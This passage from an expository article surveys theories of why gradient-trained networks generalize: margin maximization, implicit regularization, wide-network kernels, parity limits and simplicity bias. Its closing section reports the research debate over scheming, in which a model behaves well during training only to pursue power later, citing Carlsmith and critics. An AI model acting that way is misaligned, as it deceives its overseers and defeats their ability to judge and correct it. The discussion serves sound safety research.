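The loss falls as 1/t, but the error in the direction falls only as 1/log t. Soudry and colleagues prove the same rates for almost every data set, and they suggest that the slow convergence in direction is why it can help to keep training long after the training error reaches zero.

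Nacson, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, showed that the result fails for losses with heavier tails, and that steps which grow as the gradient shrinks speed up convergence to a rate of log t/√t. Vardi (2022), in the survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, says the slow rate is less of a worry because Ohad Shamir later proved that most training examples have a large enough margin for good generalization well before the direction has converged.

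For linear classifiers, the explanation is nearly complete. Gradient descent finds a large margin if there is one, and the margin bound then guarantees a limit on test error. If the labels are random, gradient descent still maximizes the margin, but the largest possible margin is small, so the bound is vacuous. These results don't explain why real data would have a large margin.

### Networks without biases or skip connections

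*Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) extended the margin result to deep networks in which multiplying all the weights by c multiplies the output by c^L. ReLU networks with L layers and no bias terms have this property. Residual networks don't, because their skip connections add terms that scale differently.

For these networks, Lyu and Li define the normalized margin as the smallest margin on any training example divided by ‖θ‖^L, where ‖θ‖ is the length of the vector of all the weights. They assume that training has brought the loss below a threshold that guarantees the network classifies every training example correctly. From then on, a smoothed version of the normalized margin never decreases, and the direction of the weights approaches points that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for maximizing the margin.

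Every maximum satisfies these conditions, but so do other points. Consider a network that computes a₁²x₁ + a₂²x₂, with one training example, x = (1, 2), labelled +1. Its normalized margin is

(a₁² + 2a₂²) / (a₁² + a₂²),

which is 2 if a₁ is zero and 1 if a₂ is zero. The second case satisfies the KKT conditions with half the best margin. Gradient descent stays there if a₂ starts at exactly zero, because the gradient for a₂ is proportional to a₂. A random start would avoid this particular trap, but the theorem does not exclude others.

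The proof for ReLU networks also assumes gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The version with ordinary steps requires a smooth network, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks. In experiments with convolutional networks on MNIST, the normalized margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data, though very slowly with a constant step size.

*Flavors of Margin* (2024) generalizes the theorem to other steepest-descent methods, each of which favours a large margin measured in its own norm. For example, a method that changes every weight by the same amount favours a large margin relative to the largest weight instead of ‖θ‖.

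Even a proof that training reaches the true maximum margin would not by itself explain test error. It would have to be combined with a margin bound for deep networks, and Nagarajan and Kolter found that those bounds were in the thousands and increased with more data.

### The effect of the starting point

Networks without nonlinearities can compute only linear functions, but their layers change what gradient descent finds. Vardi's survey describes a network whose linear weights are

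wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ²,

with every aᵢ and bᵢ starting at the same value α. The model starts at w = 0 whatever α is, and it can represent every linear function. Trained with very small steps on x = (1, 2) with label 5, it ends at these weights:

| α | w₁ | w₂ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 2.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 2.42 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 2.04 |

As α grows, the result approaches (1, 2), the fit with the smallest sum of squares. As α shrinks, it approaches (0, 2.5), the fit with the smallest sum of absolute values. Each aᵢ grows at a rate proportional to its own size and to xᵢ, so a₂ grows exponentially faster than a₁. The smaller both are at the start, the further ahead a₂ gets before the model fits the label.

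A small sum of absolute values usually means that most weights are close to zero. So the starting size of the weights, which does not affect the initial function here, determines whether training favors solutions that use few inputs or many.

### Low rank without small norm

Matrix completion is the problem of filling in the missing entries of a matrix from the known ones. This is impossible without some assumption about the matrix, usually that it has low rank. A matrix of rank r has only r linearly independent rows, so the rows of a rank-1 matrix are all multiples of a single row.

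Gunasekar and colleagues studied a related problem, recovering an unknown 50 × 50 matrix of rank 2 from 300 random measurements, far too few to determine a general matrix. They wrote the unknown matrix as a product of factors large enough to allow any rank. Gradient descent on the factors recovered the matrix well if it started close to zero and took small steps. They conjectured that it finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm among those that fit the measurements. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the amounts by which it stretches a set of perpendicular directions. They proved the conjecture only for measurements described by matrices that commute, meaning that any two of them have the same product in either order.

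*Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019) extended that proof to products of three or more matrices. But in experiments, longer products were more strongly biased toward low rank, which the nuclear norm could not explain. The paper suggested that no other norm could explain it either.

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, confirmed this with a 2 × 2 matrix whose rows are (w, 1) and (1, 0), where w is the missing entry. The nuclear norm is smallest at w = 0, where both singular values are 1. At w = 10 they are about 10.1 and 0.099, so the matrix is much closer to rank 1. Moving the matrix closer to rank 1 therefore requires a larger |w|, which increases the norm.

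From a random start near zero, gradient flow drives w towards infinity with probability at least one half. Every norm then grows without limit while the matrix approaches rank 1. This happens because the determinant keeps its initial sign throughout training, and a random start makes it positive half the time. Every exact fit has determinant −1, so a model that starts with a positive determinant can approach a fit only if w grows as the bottom-right entry shrinks to zero.

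Vardi reports that *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (2020) formally refuted the nuclear-norm conjecture. The paper gives evidence that gradient flow from an infinitesimally small initialization is equivalent to a simple procedure that raises the rank only when necessary. It is doubtful that this carries over to ordinary networks. Vardi also cites a proof that gradient flow with squared loss does not favour low-rank weight matrices in two-layer ReLU networks, at least on small data sets.

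### Very wide networks

When a network is wide enough, with suitably scaled initial weights, each weight needs to move only slightly for the network to fit its training data. Its output then stays close to a linear function of the change in the weights,

f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + g(x) · (θ − θ₀),

where θ₀ is the starting point, f₀ is the untrained network and g(x) is the gradient of its output with respect to the weights. This is linear regression with g(x) as the features. With squared loss, gradient descent therefore ends at the perfect fit closest to the initial weights.

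The result depends on the inputs only through the neural tangent kernel K(x, x′) = g(x) · g(x′), which measures how much training on one input affects the output for another. Litman and Guo (2026), in *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, work out this limit in detail. Each eigenvector of the kernel on the n training inputs is a pattern of outputs, and by time t training has fitted a share

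1 − e^(−λt/n)

of that pattern, where λ is its eigenvalue. If one pattern has λ/n = 1 and another has λ/n = 0.001, training has fitted 99.3% of the first and 0.5% of the second by t = 5. The network learns patterns with large eigenvalues first, and the test error depends on how well they match the true rule.

There are proofs of both convergence and implicit bias in this limit. But the features g(x) never change, whereas ordinary networks learn new features from the data, and Vardi considers this learning crucial to their success.

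### A theory for networks that learn features

Litman and Guo's main results, from May 2026, allow the kernel to change during training. At each step, the gradients determine which patterns of change are possible in the training outputs. Litman and Guo add up these patterns over the whole run. They use the term "reservoir" for the patterns that the run never moved, and they prove that training error in the reservoir has no effect on predictions for new inputs.

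For squared loss, they also prove that a single matrix, calculated from the training run, converts the total change in the training outputs into the exact change in the outputs for any chosen test inputs, however much the kernel changed. In their experiment, the kernel changed by several times its original size, and the calculated changes had a correlation of 0.991 with the true ones.

These two results need no assumptions about the data, so they also hold for a network that memorizes random labels. For that network, the matrix converts perfect training outputs into useless test outputs. The theorems describe a completed training run and do not show in advance that the learned function will be simple. The reservoir also cannot fully explain benign interpolation. Error in the reservoir remains on the training examples, so a network that fits every noisy label exactly has left none of the noise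 there.

Another theorem bounds the effect of noise that training does fit. If the data contain a real pattern, random batches keep pushing the weights in the same direction, and the pattern's effect grows in proportion to the training time T. Pushes from noise partly cancel, and their effect grows at most as T/√n + √(ηT/b), where η is the step size and b is the batch size. The proof assumes that replacing a couple of training examples hardly changes the relevant gradients. This form of stability has not been proved for large networks.

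The theory suggests updating a weight during training only if its average gradient in a batch is large compared with how much that gradient varies between examples. A small transformer trained this way on division modulo 97 reached 95% accuracy on held-out examples after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 with the standard optimizer AdamW.

### A single ReLU unit

In all the exact results for regression so far, gradient descent finds the weights that minimize some function R among those that fit the training data perfectly. Vardi and Shamir (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in ReLU Networks with the Square Loss*, proved that no useful R exists even for a single ReLU unit that starts from zero weights.

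Their proof uses three training examples:

| Input | Label |
|---|---|
| (3, −1, 0) | 16 |
| (4, 2, 0) | 18 |
| (0, γ, γ) | 0 |

For any positive γ, the weights (5, −1, s) fit all three examples perfectly if s is zero or negative, because the third input then gives a negative sum and the unit outputs zero. The smallest of these weights have s = 0, but gradient flow ends with s near −0.04 for γ = 1, −0.11 for γ = 2 and −0.21 for γ = 5.

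At first the third example activates the unit, and training lowers the third weight to correct the output. Once the example no longer activates the unit, the example's gradient is zero and the third weight stops changing. The final weights therefore depend on how long the example activated the unit.

The set of perfect fits is the same for all three values of γ, so if gradient descent always minimized R over that set, R would be equally small at all three end points. Vardi and Shamir extend this argument to show that R must be constant everywhere except possibly at zero, which means it cannot distinguish one nonzero solution from another.

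When gradient flow converges to a perfect fit, it still approximately minimizes the norm of the weights. The norm is at most twice the smallest possible, which is enough for a standard norm-based bound. For a network with one hidden ReLU unit and a trainable output weight, any R can express only a preference for keeping the two layers balanced in size, which has no known connection with generalization.

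The three examples are contrived, and typical data may be easier. Lai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent*, studied models with one or two ReLU units on random inputs with very many coordinates. Such inputs are nearly perpendicular, so they hardly interfere with each other during training. For n inputs with d independent coordinates of equal variance, gradient descent comes close to the smallest-weight fit but doesn't reach it, ending at a distance on the order of √(n/d).

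The proof covers ordinary steps as well as infinitely small ones, but it requires d to be well above n². With 50,000 examples, that means more than 2.5 billion coordinates, whereas a CIFAR-10 photograph has 3,072. The proof allows arbitrary labels, so closeness to the smallest-weight fit does not by itself imply a low test error.

### Steps that reduce curvature

Gradient flow leaves out the large steps and noise of real training, both of which favour flat minima. Large steps overshoot at sharp minima, and noise gradually moves the weights along the set of perfect fits towards flatter minima.

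The model with wᵢ = aᵢ² − bᵢ² shows how noise does this. We train it again on x = (1, 2), but add a small random error to the label 5 at every step. If r is the current error in the output, a step multiplies aᵢ by 1 − 4ηrxᵢ. Errors of +r and −r in successive steps don't quite cancel, because together they multiply aᵢ by 1 − 16η²r²xᵢ², which is slightly less than 1. This shrinkage is four times as strong for a₂ as for a₁, since x₂ is twice as large, but the corrections that keep the output near 5 raise a₂ only twice as fast. So w₂ slowly shrinks, and the weights drift towards (5, 0).

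That is also the flattest perfect fit, since the smallest possible trace of the Hessian is 40 for (5, 0), 72 for (1, 2) and 80 for (0, 2.5). Gradient descent can therefore reach any of the three fits on the same example with the same architecture, depending on the size of the initial weights and the noise in the labels.

Vardi cites proofs that label noise leads networks of this kind to solutions with few non-zero weights, even when the initial weights are large. For ReLU networks with one input, large steps favour smooth functions because they limit a weighted total of the function's second derivative. Such results must be proved separately for each architecture, since both sharp and flat settings of the weights can produce the same function. In 2022 Vardi described training at the edge of stability as poorly understood because the usual convergence proofs do not apply there.

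### Simple functions that gradient descent cannot find

Suppose the label is the parity of 10 unknown bits out of 100. There are about 1.7 × 10^13 ways to choose the bits, but each random example rules out about half of the remaining wrong choices, so 49 examples are enough to identify the right one with 95% probability. The function is also simple, since a circuit with 36 gates computes it.

The hard part is finding the right parity function, because different parity functions disagree on half of all inputs. A guess with nine of the ten bits right therefore matches the labels no better than chance, and nothing shows that it is close.

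Computer scientists make this precise with the statistical query model, in which a learning algorithm receives only averages of chosen quantities over the data, each with a small error. Gradient descent with large batches and some noise fits this model, because a gradient is an average over examples. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, explain that learning the parity of k bits out of n takes on the order of n^k noisy queries, whatever the architecture. For large k, such training therefore cannot learn the parity function in any reasonable time, even though a tiny circuit can compute it.

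The limit applies to methods that learn from averages over examples. A method that looks at individual examples can find the relevant bits with linear algebra if the labels have no errors.

Barak and colleagues found that stochastic gradient descent comes close to this limit on small problems. They trained 15 kinds of network on parities of 2, 3 or 4 bits out of 10, 20 or 30. With a suitable learning rate, every kind succeeded within 100,000 steps in at least a fifth of the runs. The loss typically stayed flat for a long time and then dropped suddenly.

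Barak and colleagues prove for some architectures that the gradient contains a faint signal about the relevant bits from the beginning, and that training steadily amplifies it while the loss hardly changes. A random search would sometimes succeed early by luck, but none of a million runs of one setup did, so training was not searching at random. Training thus arrived at functions of a few bits even though random initial weights were not biased toward such functions. Barak and colleagues also note that no fixed kernel can fit all these parities with a large margin, so the wide-network limit cannot explain this success.

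### Networks that imitate any learner

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, proved a limit for parities of any number of bits. If nature picks one of the 2^n parity functions at random, the test error after noisy gradient descent is at least

½ − (J/σ) · (1/m + 2^(−n))^(1/4),

where m is the batch size, σ is the amount of noise and J is the total size of the gradient steps in training on random labels. With n = 100 and enormous batches, the factor after J/σ is about 3 × 10^−8. So J/σ has to be in the millions before the error can fall noticeably below one half. This holds for every architecture and every choice of initial weights.

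With a batch size of 1, the formula guarantees nothing, and Abbe and Sandon show that the limit does disappear. For any learning algorithm that runs in polynomial time, they construct a network of polynomial size whose initial weights make stochastic gradient descent carry out the algorithm's steps. These initial weights do not depend on the function to be learned. Such a network can learn parities using linear algebra.

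With some architectures and initial weights, stochastic gradient descent can also imitate a bad learner, such as one that stores the training labels and gives arbitrary outputs on all other inputs. So it does not favor simple functions for every architecture and choice of initial weights. Nobody would build such a network for practical use, but a general theorem that gradient descent favors simple functions needs assumptions that exclude it.

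### Obstacles to a general theorem

In linear regression, the span of the data determines where training ends, so a proof doesn't need to follow the path of the weights. The loss of a deep network is not convex, and where training ends depends on the path. Most of the theorems above assume that training reaches a good fit. Abbe and Sandon note that minimizing a network's training error is NP-hard in the worst case, so proving that training reaches a good fit requires assumptions about the data or the width of the network.

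Many of the proofs also rely on limits in which the steps become infinitely small, the initial weights shrink to zero or grow to infinity, or training never stops. The order in which these limits are taken can change which solution training finds. For certain linear networks trained as classifiers, the initial weights don't affect the final solution if training continues forever. But Vardi describes a proof that if training stops at a fixed loss, even one as low as 10^−10, sufficiently large initial weights lead to a different solution. Ordinary training stops long before the loss gets that low, and is not close to any of these limits.

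Unless P equals NP, there also can't be a theorem that gradient descent always quickly finds the smallest circuit that fits the data, because that problem is computationally hard. A theorem limited to photographs or text would need a mathematical description of that data. Simon and colleagues write that real data distributions "have defied simple characterization", even though researchers can inspect every training example.

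It is also unclear which measure the theorem should be about. For x = (1, 2) with label 5, minimizing the sum of squares, the sum of absolute values or the curvature gives three different fits, and which one predicts best depends on the true rule. Vardi and Shamir suggest looking for a measure that holds only approximately, or one that depends on the data as well as the weights. They add that the dependence on the data would have to be simple. Otherwise one could define a measure that is 0 for whatever weights gradient descent returns and 1 for all others, which would be correct for every network but wouldn't explain anything.

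## Whether a preference for simple functions explains generalization (2023–2026)

No theorem shows that gradient descent finds simple functions in general. Even if training does favor them by some reasonable measure, this would explain low test error only if simple functions also tend to predict new data accurately. Since 2023, researchers and philosophers have disagreed about what could establish that they do.

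### Compressible data

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases…*, argue that real data have low Kolmogorov complexity and that neural networks are biased towards the same kind of simplicity.

Goldblum and colleagues used trained networks to compress labels, to show that the labels are simple. If a classifier gives the true label a probability of p, a standard code can store that label in about log₂(1/p) bits. The total for all the labels, plus the length of a description of the classifier, is an upper bound on the Kolmogorov complexity of the labels given the images. Random labels for the CIFAR-10 training images would almost certainly need about 166,000 bits, so even a slightly shorter code practically rules out random labels. The networks greatly compressed the labels of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and most of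 the tabular datasets the researchers tried.

They also tested whether the preference of image networks suits other data. They turned each row of tables on subjects such as airline delays and advert clicks into a small image with one pixel per column. Although these images contain no spatial patterns for a convolutional network to detect, the networks classified them well, and compression bounds came close to the test errors.

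For language models, they measured the simplicity of a number sequence by the length of the shortest formula that generates it using addition, multiplication, integer division, the number 2 and the position i. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as this length increased. GPT-3 might have learned this preference from its training text, so they also generated ten-bit sequences from copies of GPT-2 with random weights. Among these, sequences that repeat a short pattern were exponentially more common than irregular ones.

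There is strong evidence that labels are compressible, but the evidence that networks prefer simple functions is narrower because it covers only formulas and repeated patterns, which are just a few kinds of short program. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers cannot carry out many short algorithms because they do a limited amount of computation per input. *Neural Redshift* (2024) found that the preference in untrained networks depends on residual connections and layer normalization as well as the activation function.

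### A soft preference

Andrew Gordon Wilson, a coauthor of the paper on compressible data, goes further in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), arguing that understanding deep learning never required rethinking generalization. In his view, a good learner combines a very flexible class of functions with a "soft" preference for simple ones, which favors them without ruling out any others.

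Wilson's main example is a polynomial w₀ + w₁x + w₂x² + … with a penalty on each coefficient that grows with its power. If the penalty on wⱼ is 2^j · wⱼ², the penalty for a coefficient of 1 is 2 on x and 32,768 on x^15, so the fitted curve uses high powers only when they are needed to fit the data. On three test problems, a 15th-degree polynomial with a growing penalty did at least as well as ordinary polynomials of degree 2 and 15, whatever the size of the training set. A 150th-degree version fitted simple data sensibly but could also fit pure noise perfectly, so benign overfitting is not unique to neural networks.

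Wilson's guarantee is a version of the Occam bound that replaces the code with a prior probability for each function, fixed before seeing the data. Functions with a higher prior probability get lower bounds. As with PAC-Bayes bounds, a bad prior makes the bound loose but not invalid. The bound can also differ between true and random labels, which Zhang, Bengio and colleagues require of any explanation of generalization.

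Wilson adds that larger networks are easier to compress after training, so size increases both flexibility and the preference for simplicity. Wilson acknowledges that why this happens is an open question, and also regards other features of deep learning as poorly understood, including how networks learn useful representations of their inputs.

### The missing step

Sterkenburg and colleagues divide explanations of this kind into three claims: training tends to produce some of the functions that fit the training data perfectly rather than others, the functions it tends to produce are the simpler ones, and simple functions generalize better. They argue that nobody has justified the last claim.

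The classical theorems do not justify a preference for simple functions, because they concern classes of functions rather than individual ones. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a short proof that these theorems provide no reason to prefer particular functions. If every yes-or-no classifier in a class has its answers reversed on the same fixed set of inputs, however irregular that set is, the label patterns the new class can produce correspond one-to-one with those of the old class. The VC dimension is therefore the same. A class of smooth rules can become a class of very jagged ones with the same guarantee.

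The newer explanations concern single functions, which count as simple if they are smooth, have small weights or have short descriptions. These properties all depend on a choice of language or parameters, and Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that ties any of them to test error as robustly. They think the word "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the data look like an application of Occam's razor.

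Every learning method, including the classical ones, has to prefer some functions. But the classical limit on the gap between training and test error holds for whichever small class of functions one chooses, so a bad choice will probably show up as high training error. If a network can fit any labels perfectly, its training error can't reveal that it prefers the wrong functions.

They consider three ways to justify the preference. One is to assume that the world is simple. The philosopher Eddy Chen, for example, proposes as a basic principle of reasoning that simpler propositions are more likely to be laws of nature. Sterkenburg and colleagues find an assumption this general hard to believe. The success of machine learning might be evidence for it, but then the assumption can't also explain that success.

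Another possibility is that people make data simple when they collect and classify them. Sorting the world into standard images and clear categories may leave patterns that a machine can find, even if nobody puts them in by hand. This explanation is less convincing for text from the internet, which people mostly collect as it is.

The most modest option is to make separate assumptions for each kind of data. Batterman and Woodward argue that photographs have a specific statistical structure, including correlations among many pixels, and that deep networks are well suited to exploiting it. But making separate assumptions would replace a general principle with separate investigations, and the structure found in each may not count as simplicity. Teney and colleagues found tasks on which the usual preference is a disadvantage, which also suggests that no single preference suits all data.

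### Wilson's bound as a reply

Wilson's bound applies to a single function and assumes only that the data are drawn independently from one source, so it seems to supply what is missing. Sterkenburg and colleagues reply that such bounds are tight only if the functions that fit the data are probable under the chosen prior. The theorem does not establish this condition, which is an assumption about the learning problem.

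The bound would be just as valid with an arbitrary code, but almost certainly useless for real photographs. An ordinary code works better because of the properties of photographs.

But the classical theory can also guarantee a low test error only under an assumption about the data, and Sterkenburg and colleagues themselves note that Wilson's bound is essentially structural risk minimization. Their objection is therefore convincing against the general claim that simple functions generalize, but weaker against the bound. The bound does explain why a network with a short enough description has similar training and test errors.

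The available numbers are also less favourable than Wilson suggests. Wilson cites the 16.6% bound that Lotfi and colleagues computed for CIFAR-10 as surprisingly tight, but it used a prior trained on part of the data. With a prior fixed in advance, the bound was 58.2%. Noisy labels can raise such bounds by far more than they raise the test error, so the bounds are consistent with benign overfitting but are far from predicting the resulting error.

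### What any answer has to assume

The no-free-lunch theorem shows why generalization requires an assumption about the data. Suppose there are n possible inputs and k possible labels, and a learner has seen the labels of m inputs. Then k^(n−m) functions agree with those labels. For any unseen input, these functions divide equally among the k labels. So if all functions are equally likely, no learner does better than guessing on unseen inputs.

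Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with functions from the numbers 0–18 to the same numbers. The training examples are f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. About 3 × 10^20 functions fit, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values of f(0). Most people would guess f(x) = x, which gives f(0) = 0. But the remainder of

x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9

after division by 19 also fits all three examples, and it gives f(0) = 9. The straight line belongs to a class of 361 functions of the form ax + b. The cubic belongs to another class of 361 functions, x³ − 4x² + ax + b. The finite-class bound has the same complexity term for both classes, so the preference for the straight line must come from somewhere else.

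A learner can't get its preference for some functions over others from experience alone, because learning which preferences work is itself a learning problem. Suppose somebody has solved a thousand problems, and the function was simple each time. If all sequences of problems are equally likely, the next function is still equally likely to be any function. This is a mathematical version of David Hume's problem of induction, the question of why past patterns should continue.

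Goldblum and colleagues' compression results are strong evidence that functions are not all equally likely in practice. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) showed that the No Free Lunch theorem no longer holds if functions with lower Kolmogorov complexity are more likely, but this result assumes that weighting. Any explanation of low test error needs some assumption that favours certain functions, and the main question is how to defend it.

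### Accessible instead of simple

Goldblum and colleagues defend their assumption by pointing to its success on real data. Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute that real data have been compressible, but they ask in which language the data are compressible and why future data should be too. They propose preferring accessible functions, meaning those that a short program could produce using all the information already available.

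Ebtekar and colleagues start from Solomonoff induction, an idealized method from the 1960s that averages the predictions of all possible programs. A program of L bits gets a weight of 2^(−L), so short programs count for much more. They also give every program access to a store of existing information, such as the contents of a computer and the internet. The choice of programming language then matters less, because a program can use any language in the store by including a short instruction for finding it.

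They compare this method with rival predictors by the logarithmic loss used for language models, measured in bits. On any sequence of data, the method's total loss exceeds a rival's by at most

the information about the data that is in the rival's code but not in the store,

plus a constant. If the rival's code contains 1,000 bits of such information about 50,000 labels, its advantage is at most 0.02 bits per label, apart from the constant. They also prove that no short program can be expected to create this kind of information. A rival can therefore win by a large margin only if its code already contained part of the answer.

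This is a reason to use the method even if the world is not simple, but it does not guarantee a low error. If the data have no accessible pattern, the method fails and so does every realistic alternative. The theorem also doesn't hold when error is measured by counting mistakes. For any method that must give a definite yes or no each time, there is a sequence on which every answer is wrong, even though either always answering yes or always answering no would be right at least half the time.

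No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly. Ebtekar and colleagues think that modern AI systems roughly approximate it, partly because of Buzaglo's results on narrow networks and Jacot's on small circuits. They leave open whether the preference in those results extends to all short programs and whether practical training methods share it. The theorem doesn't explain the test error of an actual network, because it doesn't show that the network comes close to the ideal method or that the data are predictable from the available information.

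### Inputs unlike the training data

All these bounds for networks assume that test inputs come from the same source as the training inputs. When the source changes, a preference for simplicity can do harm.

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, built data sets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. They measured a feature's simplicity by how many straight pieces a decision boundary needs to separate the classes using that feature. In one data set, a single threshold on one feature separates the two classes. The other 49 features each have five alternating bands, which require four thresholds. They also made images with a handwritten digit above a photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck.

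To find out which features a trained network used, they replaced one feature at a time with its value from a randomly chosen example. Replacing the simplest feature reduced performance to chance, while replacing all the others made no difference. In the combined images, the networks used only the digit, so they would misclassify a truck below a zero.

The preference can also raise test error on inputs like those in the training data. Shah and colleagues made the simplest feature uninformative for 10% of the examples, which limits any classifier that uses it alone to 95% accuracy. A classifier could still reach 100% by using any one of the more complex features, but the networks relied on the simplest one. These data sets are artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same thing happens widely.

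Later work made the result more precise for networks with one hidden layer. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, rigorously defined the bias and showed that these networks have it. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, proved that when the initial weights are small, the hidden units align with a few directions early in training, regardless of the number of units. For one type of data, the bias became stronger later in training.

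The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as choosing the rule with the lowest total of

bits to describe the rule + n × (extra bits per label because the rule predicts imperfectly).

Suppose the task is to classify birds, and three rules are available:

| Rule based on | Bits to describe | Extra bits per label |
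|---|---|---|
| Background colour | 100 | 0.2 |
| Shape of the bird | 1,100 | 0.1 |
| Shape plus details of each location | 6,100 | 0 |

The colour rule has the lowest total with fewer than 10,000 examples, the shape rule with 10,000 to 50,000, and the rule with location details with more than 50,000. Only the shape rule would work in a new location, so more data can help at first and later do harm. In experiments with coloured digits, networks switched features in the order this theory predicts.

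### Hidden goals

A dispute about AI safety also depends on which functions count as simple. Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) examines whether training might produce a model that behaves well only to gain power later, which he calls scheming. One argument is that almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to behave well during training, so training could select a very simple goal. An honest model needs the goal its designers intended, which may be more complex. Carlsmith gives this argument limited weight because an advanced model would have to represent the designers' goal anyway to understand what they want, so having a simpler goal might make the model only slightly simpler overall, and scheming requires extra reasoning. He gives more weight to a looser argument that many more goals lead to scheming than to honest behaviour.

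Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024), in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom*, reply that the same kind of counting would prove that neural networks always overfit. Of the functions that fit the training data, far more fail on new inputs than succeed, yet trained networks usually generalize. They also object that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means a short description in a code that matches what training prefers, calling schemers simple only restates that they are likely. If it means a short description in human language, training may not favor functions that are simple in that sense. A network may also have no separate part that stores its goal, in which case the simplicity of the goal alone is irrelevant.

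The comparison with overfitting is a good objection to counting all goals equally, but it does not show that training favours honest models. Networks generalize to inputs like those in training, on which a scheming model would also behave well. Ebtekar and colleagues describe the same ambiguity without mentioning goals. If some condition holds throughout training but not afterwards, examples of safe behaviour fit the rules "always be safe" and "be safe only while the condition holds" equally well. Held-out examples from the same source can't distinguish the two rules, and nobody has a measure of simplicity that reliably predicts which one a network will learn.
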